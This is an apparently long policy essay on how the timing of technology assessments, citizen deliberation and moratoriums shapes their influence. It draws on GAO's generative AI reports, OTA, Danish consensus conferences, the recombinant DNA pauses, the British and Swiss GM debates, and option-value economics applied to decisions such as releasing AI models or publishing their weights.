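GAO published its main assessment of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, 22 months after two senators requested it. On 22 June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Senators Markey (2023) and Peters asked for a detailed assessment of the technology's harms, which they said required "urgent study". Their 13 questions ranged from energy use to human extinction, and one asked whether commercial pressure was cutting the time companies spent on testing. GAO agreed within days, according to FedScoop's *Congressional watchdog agrees to take on generative AI assessment*. But work on the main assessment started only in November, according to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence*, and GAO published it about 17 months later, on 22 April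 2025.

Congress waited 22 months for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but GAO had published a Spotlight on generative AI nine days before the senators wrote, and it finished two other assessments of the technology in 2024. The 2025 report explains that GAO could make few definitive statements about the risks because the technology was changing quickly and developers kept some key technical information secret. More staff might have shortened the study, but could not have made companies disclose how much energy and water their models used.

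Another GAO report came out after the policy it covered had changed. In 2024 a Senate committee asked GAO to review how the Pentagon was carrying out its guidance on responsible AI. The Pentagon adopted a strategy that put speed first in January 2026, and GAO published its review the following October. The review, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, was an audit, not a technology assessment. In it, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on similar issues, which the Pentagon evidently had not done. GAO had made those recommendations in time but could not enforce them.

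GAO's newer work is more up to date. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, includes an incident from that June in which an attacker used AI agents to write malware that security products would miss. One of its 16 policy options would restrict autonomous AI in consequential cybersecurity functions until it was certified, which is a conditional pause on one use of the technology. GAO also warns that the government still moves too slowly for the threat. GAO plans to hire more AI experts over the next few years, according to *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026).

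Blair thinks GAO has not yet matched OTA's peer review and use of outside experts, though GAO met for several days with experts from government, industry and academia for the cybersecurity assessment. Neither body has asked a panel of ordinary citizens to reach a verdict.

### Danish consensus conferences

Denmark's parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986, partly to encourage informed public debate, according to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*. A year later the board held its first consensus conference. In this format, a panel of 12 to 16 ordinary citizens spends two preparatory weekends learning about the subject and deciding what to ask. It then questions experts, interest groups and policymakers at a public conference, according to *The Danish Consensus Conference*. The members withdraw to write a verdict they can all endorse, then present it to politicians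 and the press.

The panel therefore meets for about a week in total, more than a typical citizens' jury but less than half as long as the full assemblies in Canada and Ireland. The board also planned its conferences around parliament's calendar. *Consensus Conferences*, an encyclopedia article, says the process begins several months before parliament has to deal with the issue. Starting early satisfies the lead-time condition, but only if the organisers know when the decision will come.

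Three conferences took place at very different points in a technology's life:

- **Gene technology in industry and agriculture, 1987.** Parliament afterwards decided not to fund work on animals under a biotechnology research programme. Genetically modified animals were still years from any farm.
- **Infertility, 1993.** Thirteen citizens met at the parliament from 29 October to 1 November. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation had been born in Britain 15 years earlier. Participedia, a database of public participation, credits the conference with changing people's knowledge and attitudes. Parliament passed a general law on assisted reproduction in 1997, but that is too long afterwards to assume that the panel caused it.
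- **Gene therapy, 1995.** The panel met 17 years before the European Union approved its first gene therapy. Members had plenty of time to influence policy but little evidence of how such treatments would work in practice, as the Collingridge dilemma predicts.

The first case is the most encouraging, because parliament could easily follow a sceptical panel's advice. It only had to leave something out of a budget, and no farmer had to give up an animal already in use. A parliament that wanted to withdraw a popular chatbot would face much more resistance.

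Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed and interviewed members of parliament about the conferences. Joss concluded that public participation should support assessment by elected institutions, not replace it, and works better where civil society is strong. This suggests that the format may not be as influential in another country. Questioning experts in public also gave citizens unusual power over them, although Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, noted that few researchers had studied these exchanges closely.

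Although the board timed its work carefully, the Danish government stopped funding it as a public body, and it has been an independent foundation since 2012. Like OTA, the board had depended on politicians who could end its funding.

### Assessment during research and design

OTA and the Danish board advised politicians from outside the laboratory. In the Netherlands, scholars and officials developed constructive technology assessment in the 1980s to influence the people who design technology. Arie Rip and Johan Schot, two of its main theorists, wanted users and others who might be affected to take part while designers could still make changes cheaply. For a new hospital monitor, for example, nurses might tell the engineers which alarms they would ignore, and patients might object to constant recording. The engineers could then alter the next prototype without waiting for a parliamentary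 report.

This approach replaces one large decision with many small ones, so advice that comes too late for one prototype can still improve another. Similarly, OpenAI's survey came too late for some versions of the Model Spec but led to changes in later wording. However, the engineers may listen and change nothing. Even when they take the advice, they are deciding how to build the monitor, and the discussion may never cover whether patients want one.

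David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz, two American scholars of science policy, proposed real-time technology assessment in 2002. They wanted to build the study of social effects into research programmes from the start, with four kinds of work running side by side:

- Researchers study how society responded to similar technologies in the past.
- They map who is funding and doing the new research, and what it is for.
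- They track what scientists and the public know and think about it as it develops.
- They analyse its possible effects, with the public taking part, and give the results to the scientists while they are still choosing what to work on.

A real-time assessment is under way before a decision comes up. If an AI company allowed one, social scientists and a standing citizens' panel could learn about a model during its training and say what worried them before the company set a release date. The panel would still need time to discuss test results, but it would already understand the subject.

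Access is the main obstacle. A government that pays for research can make cooperation a condition of the grant. After 2005, the US National Science Foundation funded a centre at Arizona State University to apply the method to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. But frontier AI companies pay for their own research and guard it closely. The outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit would have much of the necessary access, but their job is to check safety commitments, and nobody has asked them to find out what the public wants.

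### Lateness, authority and political interest

Three cases have dates that make it possible to ask what limited an assessment's influence.

| Technology | Assessment | Political decision | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| American missile defence | OTA papers in 1984, 1985 and 1988 | President Reagan announced the programme in 1983, and Congress funded it | Never built as first planned |
| Animal gene technology in Denmark | Consensus conference in 1987 | Parliament then left it out of a research programme | Still years away |
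| Generative AI in the United States | Requested in June 2023, published in April 2025 | Members introduced a bill on its environmental effects in February 2024, which had not passed by April 2025 | ChatGPT public from November 2022 |

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published its first paper on Reagan's missile shield after he announced the plan but long before any deployment. The paper, by the physicist Ashton Carter, concluded that the shield would not work as the president had described it. Three outside reviewers praised the paper, while the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA's staff of trying to discredit the programme. Congress kept funding missile defence through all three of OTA's assessments. Faster work would have made little difference, because supporters of the shield rejected the conclusion and OTA had no authority to make anyone act on it.

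The Danish panel had no authority either, but its advice reached parliament when members were about to spend public money and could easily decide not to. The timing helped, and so did parliament's willingness to listen, since it had created the board to hear from citizens.

GAO was late on generative AI, because tens of millions of people were already using chatbots before the senators wrote their letter. But the delay does not explain why Congress failed to act. The bill's sponsors knew what they wanted without GAO's assessment, but they still needed votes. They introduced the bill, which would have directed a federal agency to develop standards for measuring AI's environmental effects, nearly 15 months before GAO finished. When the assessment came out, Markey used it to urge colleagues to pass the bill, according to *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (2025),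 a statement from his office.

Lack of political interest therefore explains more of these results than delay does. Three cases are too few to prove this, especially since people remember controversial studies best. But the cases suggest that speeding up assessment is worthwhile mainly when legislators are undecided and waiting for evidence, as some were during the Clean Air Act debate.

### What carries over to AI

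Delay does more harm with AI than it did with most of the technologies OTA studied. Power lines and weapons take years to build, so a report that missed one vote could still inform the next. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that US federal agencies' use of generative AI rose ninefold from 2023 to 2024. At that rate, use would grow more than twentyfold during a 17-month study. If use grew by 20% a year, as it might for a slower technology, the increase would be about 30%. Rules can also change during a study. The White House substantially revised its guidance to agencies while GAO was still working on that report.

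Facts about particular AI models go out of date faster than policy options do. An estimate of how much electricity chatbots use may be out of date within months, while an option such as requiring human approval for consequential actions can stay useful through several generations of AI. GAO could publish the lasting material as a full assessment and update the facts in Spotlights every three months. OTA adopted a similar arrangement before it closed, adding short papers to its long reports.

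OTA's history offers two other lessons for an office that advises on AI. The office needs support from ordinary legislators as well as committee chairs, or it may not survive a change of majority. It also needs a way to get information. OTA's board could issue subpoenas but never did, because members who chaired committees could demand documents themselves. Without such backing, an AI office would have to rely on what AI companies chose to disclose.

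Assessments of frontier AI usually lack the link to a government decision that earlier technology assessments often had. OTA often studied technologies that Congress was funding or regulating, and the Danish board advised a parliament with a scheduled debate. When a company releases a frontier model, Congress usually has no decision to make, so only the company could act on even an excellent, timely assessment. Approval before release, as in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, would change that by requiring a regulator to decide on each model. GAO or a citizens' panel could prepare for that decision months before the company applied.

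## When a moratorium gave the public time to deliberate

OTA and the Danish Board of Technology studied technologies while development continued. Under a moratorium, people stop the work first, then discuss it and decide whether to continue. Scientists or governments have tried this at least four times with genetic engineering. Two of the halts ended within eight months, and another has been in force since 2005.

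### Cambridge's review board

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join genes from one species to the DNA of another, often inside bacteria. They called the product recombinant DNA. Some feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ranked laboratory precautions from P1, the lightest, to P4, the strictest.

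In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the university announced a public meeting about the laboratory in a newspaper's classified section, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected to the plan, and a local weekly put it on the cover on 8 June. The cover story brought in the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had quarrelled with Harvard for years and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard.

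The city council held two crowded hearings. On 7 July it voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" halt on experiments that needed P3 or P4 precautions, according to *Current Opinion* by Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists who wanted public control over the research. Scheffler describes the halt as covering all recombinant DNA work, but Time's 1977 *Doomsday* also limits it to the riskier experiments. Harvard and MIT agreed to the halt at the council's request, and they had good reason to, because Massachusetts cities had broad powers to stop anything that endangered public health.

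The council also asked for a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter published by the City of Cambridge (1976). He rejected a panel of experts because the dispute had started among scientists, and he doubted he could find experts without a settled view. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected each side to spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. He chose residents instead, including a nun from a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a former mayor.

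Sullivan picked the members himself, so the board was not a mini-public. Not all of them were neutral, since the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky was close to Science for the People. But they met twice a week for four months, according to Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation, more than three times Involve's minimum for a citizens' assembly. When three months proved too short, the council extended the halt by another three.

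The board reported on 21 December and unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead with extra safeguards. On 7 February 1977 the council voted nine to none to adopt nearly all of its advice. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH's guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whereas the NIH could bind only the researchers it funded. The ordinance also required P3 experiments to use bacteria that the NIH had certified as unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, and it banned anything more dangerous. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories.

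Deliberation took 24 weeks, from the council's vote to the board's report, and the council took seven more weeks to act on it. Cambridge was much quicker than Climate Assembly UK, partly because the council that commissioned the advice could also turn it into law. The question was also much narrower. Sullivan had asked whether P3 research might harm public health in the city, and the board set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering.

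Some of the people who lost respected the result. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who had encouraged Vellucci to act, told The Harvard Crimson that the board had "exercised sober judgement". But Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci voted for the ordinance only after the council had defeated his total ban, and that he filed an affidavit to record his opposition.

### What the halt cost Cambridge

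Scientists outside the city carried on. Councillor Barbara Ackermann, who supported the ordinance, thought a ban would be useless because if scientists couldn't do the work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Harvard had not yet built its P3 laboratory, so the halt probably did little to disrupt its research. The stricter rules that followed were more disruptive. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that they forbade work the NIH allowed, and the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took important gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory.

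Companies came to like the rules. Biogen, an early biotechnology firm, chose Cambridge for its American laboratory in 1980, even though it knew the city was stricter than its neighbours. According to an internal document, "the battle […] has been fought" in Cambridge, while nobody knew what the surrounding towns would do. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, first wanted to open in Somerville, which had no rules, but 200 residents turned up to question the plan and the city refused a permit. The firm opened in Boston after a similar dispute, then moved to Cambridge in 1982.

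Scheffler argues that settled local rules helped the industry grow. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world. The universities may have contributed more to this growth than the rules did, since Biogen's scientific advisers insisted on being close to Harvard or MIT. Still, a six-month halt and strict rules did not drive the industry away.

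A 1978 ordinance accidentally repealed the city's rules, and the mistake was discovered only when Biogen asked about a site. Biogen then helped the city write new rules, which the council passed in 1981.

### The scientists' pause

Two years before the Cambridge vote, biologists had stopped some of this research themselves. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour-causing viruses, to DNA that could copy itself. The committee had no power to enforce the pause, but Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say it was "universally observed". They helped organise the pause, so they are not neutral witnesses, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant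 DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* supports their claim.

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide what to do next. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg drew up the final guest list himself. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the conference ended. Science for the People sent an open letter asking for the pause to continue until the public could take part in the decision, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. On the last morning the scientists voted overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards and that "the pause is over". An NIH committee adopted their statement as interim rules the next day.

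The pause had lasted 32 weeks, about a week longer than Cambridge took to go from its first vote to its ordinance, so ordinary citizens could have considered the question in that time. But the organisers wanted a technical meeting. Berg and Singer say they left ethics off the agenda on purpose, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications still seemed remote.

This had advantages. The scientists wrote workable rules quickly, Congress passed no restrictive law, and the NIH could relax its guidelines as evidence accumulated. But lawyers at the conference had warned that the public would insist on a say, and 16 months later people in Cambridge did. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations and anxiety after Asilomar. Inviting the public might not have prevented all of that, because people in Cambridge were objecting to a particular laboratory near their homes.

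Berg and Singer report that scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments by 1995 without any documented harm to public health. Nobody could have known this in 1974, so it doesn't make the pause foolish. But it means that neither Asilomar nor Cambridge tested whether a halt can contain a danger that turns out to be real.

### "GM Nation?"

British farmers waited much longer for genetically modified (GM) crops. In 1999 the government and the industry agreed that nobody would plant them commercially until scientists had finished farm-scale trials. The trials compared wildlife in fields of GM crops bred to survive particular weedkillers with wildlife in ordinary fields. In 2001 an official advisory commission recommended a public debate as well, and in July 2002 the government agreed. It promised to take the results of the debate into account, along with the trials, a review of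 the science and a study of the economics.

Organisers held nine small workshops in November 2002, mostly with ordinary citizens, to find out which questions people wanted to discuss. The main debate, "GM Nation?", ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003 and had three parts:

- **Open meetings.** About 1,000 people went to six national events. There were also around 40 regional meetings and an estimated 600 local ones.
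- **A website.** Visitors could read about GM crops and send in their views. More than 36,000 people filled in questionnaires there or at the meetings.
- **Closed groups.** Organisers recruited 77 people to reflect the population. They met twice in ten groups, and spent the two weeks in between reading about the subject and keeping diaries.

The report, published on 24 September, found that people were generally uneasy about GM crops, wanted more research and gave little support to early commercial planting, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*. Their concerns grew as they engaged with the subject. More than half of participants said farmers should never grow GM crops, and only 2% would be happy to eat GM food, according to a news report reprinted in GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*.

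Critics objected that anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form, so committed opponents were likely to be over-represented. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) describes a MORI survey, commissioned by the debate's independent evaluators, which found that only 36% of the public opposed GM food. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap between the survey and the debate, because the people surveyed had not spent an evening discussing the subject. The evaluators also concluded that the survey supported the debate's broader findings better than critics had suggested.

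The closed groups could have settled the matter, since their members resembled the population and had time to think. But there were about 470 questionnaires for every group member. Spending the money on more groups would have been a better way to learn the public's considered judgement.

### Years of delay and six weeks of debate

The trials gave Britain several years to hold a thorough deliberation, but the main debate took only six weeks. It ended 90 days before the trial results came out on 16 October, so participants could not discuss them. The Open University calls the timescale very rushed and too "late-in-the-day". *Conduct of the GM public debate*, a House of Commons committee report, describes the exercise as innovative but only modestly successful in some areas.

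The government announced its decision in March 2004. It rejected a general ban and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape, which had been worse for wildlife in the trials. It approved one type of GM maize with conditions, but the manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew the maize within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

That decision followed the trial results more closely than the debate. Participants in the debate had worried about health, the power of large companies and whether they could trust the government, and the trials' counts of weeds and insects did not address those concerns. The debate may have made ministers more cautious about the conditions, though there is no good way to separate its influence from that of newspapers and campaigners. Farmers in North America had been growing GM crops since the 1990s and continued to do so throughout.

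### Switzerland's temporary ban

People who oppose a pause on AI often fear that it would never end. Switzerland is the best evidence for that fear, because its five-year ban on GM crops and animals in farming is now due to last 25 years. Voters approved the ban in November 2005. It stopped farmers from growing GM crops commercially and using GM animals, but researchers could still run field trials and shops could still sell imported GM food. According to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, parliament has extended the ban several times, most recently in June 2025 until the end of 2030.

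The first extension was meant to allow time for research. Supporters of the ban had promised voters that it would let scientists work out principles that were not yet available, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture*. In 2016 the government proposed confining GM crops to special zones, but the ban continued. In 2022 parliament extended it for a fourth time and asked for a draft law by mid-2024 on newer methods such as gene editing. The government missed that deadline, and Swissinfo reported in October 2024 that officials were still preparing to consult on a draft. Parliament therefore faced a legal gap when the ban was next due to expire. The committee that proposed the fifth extension had asked for two years, but the government persuaded both chambers to allow five.

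The Swiss ban on GM crops lapses unless parliament renews it, and parliament has renewed it five times. In 2025 the lower house voted for the extension by 153 to 42, Swissinfo reported, and nobody in the upper house voted against. The Swiss may simply not want GM crops, but in that case parliament could have passed a permanent ban and defended it openly. Repeated extensions let it keep the ban while saying that the decision was still to come.

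Waiting also cost little, because Swiss shoppers could buy imports and most farmers had never used the product they lost. A halt on frontier AI would cost companies and customers far more, so the pressure to end it would be much stronger.

### When delay led to a decision

| Halt | Who could enforce it | Did others carry on? | Who used the time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' pause, 1974–75 | Nobody | Apparently not | Invited scientists | A vote at Asilomar, followed by NIH rules |
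| Cambridge, 1976–77 | The city, through its health powers | Yes, outside the city | A board of residents | A city ordinance |
| Britain, 1999–2004 | The government, with the industry's agreement | Yes, abroad | Scientists, and the public for six weeks | Trial results and a government decision |
| Switzerland, since 2005 | The federal government | Yes, abroad | Mostly researchers, officials and legislators | Nothing so far |

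The moratoriums that ended had something ready to replace them. Cambridge's board could add to the NIH's guidelines instead of writing rules from nothing. The organisers at Asilomar stayed up all night to finish a statement for the scientists to vote on. Britain already had a system for approving individual crops. Switzerland keeps extending its ban because, after years, it still has no agreed law to replace it.

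If Congress halted frontier AI now, it would be closer to Switzerland's position, because it has not passed any of the three main bills. The companies' planned standards body might supply some tests, but nobody outside the industry would have agreed to them. A law imposing a halt could reduce the danger by specifying who must write the replacement rules and by when.

Deliberation also has to start promptly. Cambridge's city manager named a board within a month of the council's vote, and the council gave the board more time when it needed it. Britain had a far longer halt but didn't hold its main debate until near the end. Legislators working on AI could copy Cambridge's prompt start fairly easily. They could also copy its narrow question, for example by asking a citizens' panel which capabilities a model must lack before it can be released.

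Enforcement is harder to copy. Cambridge dealt mainly with two universities that could not move, and the scientists of 1974 belonged to a small field that relied heavily on public grants. There are also only a few frontier AI companies, but they raise their own money and compete for customers, whereas nobody was yet selling products made with recombinant DNA when the pause began. Biogen's later behaviour is a little more encouraging. It accepted inspections and fees in Cambridge but resisted having to reapply for its permit every year. AI companies might likewise object less to strict rules than to a halt that a government could keep extending.

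The largest difference is where the danger falls. Strict local rules gave Cambridge residents less to fear from a leaking laboratory, whatever scientists did in New York. An epidemic could have spread from New York, but the council was mostly worried about the laboratory nearby. A city that stopped a company from training a frontier model would get much less protection, because people could use a similar model from elsewhere within months. A halt on AI in the city's own schools would work better. The city could suspend a tutoring program for six months while a board of residents studied it, and its pupils would be unaffected even if every other city carried on.

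## Reversibility as the test for which decisions to slow

One proposal is to slow only the AI decisions that people cannot undo. Publishing a model's weights would be slowed because the company can never get them back, while a school could adopt an AI tutor without delay because it can usually drop the tutor at the end of term. Pauses and waiting periods would then apply to relatively few decisions, and citizens could deliberate about the others after they had taken effect.

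The lead-time condition is easier to meet when somebody can reverse a decision. Let R be the time after a release during which the company could still withdraw the model at an acceptable cost. A deliberation can affect the outcome if

D + U ≤ L + R.

In the earlier example, the company gave two months' notice, but the assembly and the company's response took thirteen months. If the company could still withdraw the model a year after release, the process would have fourteen months, and the assembly's advice would arrive in time. When a company publishes weights, R is zero, so all thirteen months have to come before publication.

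### Option value

The theory behind the proposal comes from economists who studied irreversible environmental damage. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about environmental costs will justify restricting an activity in some important cases. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

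Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the simplest version of the argument. A landowner can develop a piece of land now, develop it in a second period or preserve it, and development is permanent. Nobody yet knows whether the land will be worth more developed or preserved, but the owner will find out before the second period starts. Developing now gives up the chance to act on that knowledge, and option value is what that chance is worth.

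Keeping a choice open benefits an owner only if they can learn more before deciding. The OECD lists this chance to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry established the result for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount of development. Later economists doubted that it held more generally. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) concludes that it usually does, and that the two real exceptions it examines are special cases.

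### A two-period example

Suppose a company can release a model now or wait. Releasing it now brings society a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, the model brings another 10 if it is safe, which has a probability of 0.9, or a loss of 150 if it is harmful. If nobody can withdraw the model, releasing it now is worth

10 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 150) = 10 + 9 − 15 = 4.

If the company waits, learns the truth and releases the model only if it is safe, it gives up the first 10 but avoids the loss. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it is better than releasing immediately, even though an immediate release would do more good than harm on average.

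If the company can instead withdraw a harmful model before the second period, the loss never happens, and releasing now is worth 10 + 9 = 19.

Finally, suppose the only way to learn about the danger is to release the model. A company that waited would know no more in the second period, when a release would be worth 9 − 15 = −6. It would never release the model, so waiting is worth 0, and even an irreversible release in the first period is better.

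| | People can learn the truth by waiting | Only a release reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **The company can withdraw the model** | Release now: 19. Wait: 9 | Release now: 19. Wait: 0 |
| **Nobody can withdraw it** | Release now: 4. Wait: 9 | Release now: 4. Wait: 0 |

Waiting wins in only one of the four cases. A rule that delayed every irreversible decision would therefore delay some of them for nothing.

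A company that ignored what it could learn by waiting would value waiting at 0 instead of 9. That difference of 9 is the option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing it with the net advantage of waiting, which here is 9 − 4 = 5. If the model brought in 20 in the first period, an irreversible release would be worth 14, more than the 9 from waiting, so the company should release it even though the option value would still be 9. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the original theory never ruled out irreversible actions.

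The answer also depends on how likely harm is and how well the tests detect it. Waiting loses 10 and prevents an expected loss of 150 times the probability of harm, so it is better than releasing now only if that probability is above one in fifteen. If the tests can miss a harmful model, waiting is better only if they have a more than two-in-three chance of catching it.

Testers can estimate the probability, but the figure of 150 depends partly on how bad people think the loss would be. If a citizens' panel put the loss at only 90, an irreversible release would be worth 10, slightly more than waiting.

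### Acemoglu and Lensman on slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors will be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. A sector should adopt the new technology once

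G > μ × λ × η × H.

Here G is what the sector gains by using the new technology now, μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive. η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and H is what it would lose in that case. If η is close to zero, so is the right side, and the sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better.

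In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. In the least dangerous sectors, a disaster would cancel out everything the new technology produced. While μ remains at 20%, even those sectors should wait until the new technology is 25% more productive than the old one. If only 5% of the sectors using it could not switch back, a 2.5% advantage would be enough.

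Full adoption takes about 40 years in the example, and almost 60 if the new technology improves faster. Faster improvement slows adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay matters less.

These figures come from an example and are not a forecast. At the example's interest rate, the mathematics works only if the new technology's productivity grows by less than 4% a year, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions. They model how quickly businesses adopt a technology, not whether a laboratory should build it.

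The more useful result is that the tax on using the technology should be higher in sectors where adoption is more likely to be irreversible. The tax is meant to slow firms, which adopt too quickly on their own because they bear only part of the damage. If a government can't set a different tax for each sector, it can let firms in the less dangerous sectors decide when to adopt and make those in the most dangerous ones wait until people know more about the technology.

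### Gans on learning through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that how widely people use the technology doesn't affect how fast they learn about its danger. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which wider use makes a hidden harm more likely to show up.

Gans finds that if people can discover AI's harm by using it and can then reverse adoption, they should adopt it sooner than if they could learn nothing. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and harmful AI also does damage of 10 in each. Somebody who can't learn should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 10%. Somebody who will discover any harm after one period, and can then stop, should accept a chance of up to about 18%. In Gans's model, the first period's damage happens before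 the harm is discovered, whereas in the two-period example above the company withdraws its AI model before it does any harm.

When adoption is irreversible and only use reveals the harm, how much AI people should adopt depends on their initial expectations. Optimists should adopt less than they otherwise would, because AI might prove harmful and they could not undo the adoption. Pessimists, who would otherwise have avoided AI altogether, may have reason to adopt a little to learn whether it is harmful.

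Which kind of learning applies is a factual question, and the answer varies from one harm to another. Fisher and Hanemann point out that an oil company has to drill to find out how much oil lies off the California coast, but a biologist can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down. They think environmental damage is usually more like the forest case. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs, and less well when the effects of AI depend on how people respond. Laboratory tests can show whether a model helps people make a weapon, but they can't easily show what happens to a generation of pupils who all have the same chatbot.

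Even when a harm shows up only in use, a small trial may be enough to reveal it, just as an oil company starts with exploratory wells. In the two-period example, suppose the AI company first releases the model to a tenth of its users, with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the possible loss. If the trial reveals the truth, it is worth 1 + 9 − 1.5 = 8.5, even if nobody in the trial can ever stop using the model. That is more than twice the value of a full irreversible release and nearly as good as learning the truth without risking any loss.

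*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar case to businesses deciding whether to adopt AI. A firm that runs a pilot learns how to use the technology without committing to it, while a firm that only waits learns nothing about its own needs. The paper also cautions that a sequence of decisions contains a real option only if the possible loss is limited and the firm will have a genuine choice later. If a company will release its model whatever a trial or a citizens' panel finds, it has no such choice, and delaying the release has no option value.

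### Collingridge's correctable decisions

Arrow and Fisher's method needs a probability of harm, which Collingridge doubted anyone could know early in a technology's life. He therefore preferred decisions that are easy to correct. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that people can find and fix a mistake in such a decision quickly and cheaply, and that the mistake does little damage in the meantime.

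That is a stricter test than reversibility. A company may be able to switch off a model in a minute, but if it takes three years to notice the harm, the decision was not easy to correct. Undoing a decision also doesn't necessarily undo its effects. According to a guest article in Business & Finance, Thomas Midgley Jr. developed both a lead additive for petrol and the refrigerant Freon. Governments eventually banned both, but only after people had suffered lead poisoning and the ozone layer had thinned.

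Collingridge accepted that flexibility is expensive. In the two-period example, being able to withdraw the model raises the value of an immediate release from 4 to 19, so that ability would be worth giving up as much as 15 for. But if waiting would also reveal the truth, the company could get 9 by waiting, so the ability to withdraw is worth only 10.

Croy objects that nobody can make this calculation when it matters. If engineers in 1908 could not foresee that cars would pollute the air, they could not have known what it would cost to monitor the pollution either. Without some prediction, people can't tell how much to spend on flexibility. Croy would therefore no longer demand that every technology be easy to correct, and would ensure only that some of the alternatives under development can be corrected easily. This amendment is sensible, and AI developers are now better placed than the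 engineers of 1908 because they can already name several dangers to prepare for.

### Five AI decisions

People can reverse an AI decision only if reversal is technically, economically and politically possible. It is technically possible if someone can restore the earlier situation, economically possible if they can afford to, and politically possible if those with the power to do it would do so despite opposition. A decision that is technically easy to reverse can still be almost permanent if reversal is too expensive or those in power won't do it.

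| Decision | Technical | Economic | Political | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a hosted model, which runs only on the company's servers | Easy | Cheap at first, expensive once businesses rely on it | Harder as it becomes popular | Release it, and review it early |
| Publishing a model's weights | Impossible | No price would recover every copy | No law would reach every copy | Wait for tests and deliberation |
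| Using a new model for AI research | Easy to stop, hard to undo | The company may lose its lead | Up to managers, unless the law steps in | Wait for tests |
| Changing a behaviour rule | Usually easy | Usually cheap | Usually easy | Change it, and review it later |
| Mass adoption that makes people dependent | Possible | Very expensive | Very hard | Start small, and keep alternatives |

A company that hosts a model can withdraw it but cannot undo everything people have done with it. If someone used the model to steal medical records, switching it off would not make the records private again. A hosted release therefore counts as reversible only for harms that build up slowly enough for the company to notice and stop. The release should be reviewed in the first few months, before customers have built their businesses around the model.

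A company can't test the release of a model's weights with a small trial, because one person who downloads them can copy them for everyone else. But it can host the model first and let testers try to remove its safeguards in private. That should reveal many of the dangers while the company can still decide not to publish. Waiting has much less value if someone else has already published an equally capable model, because the dangers then exist anyway.

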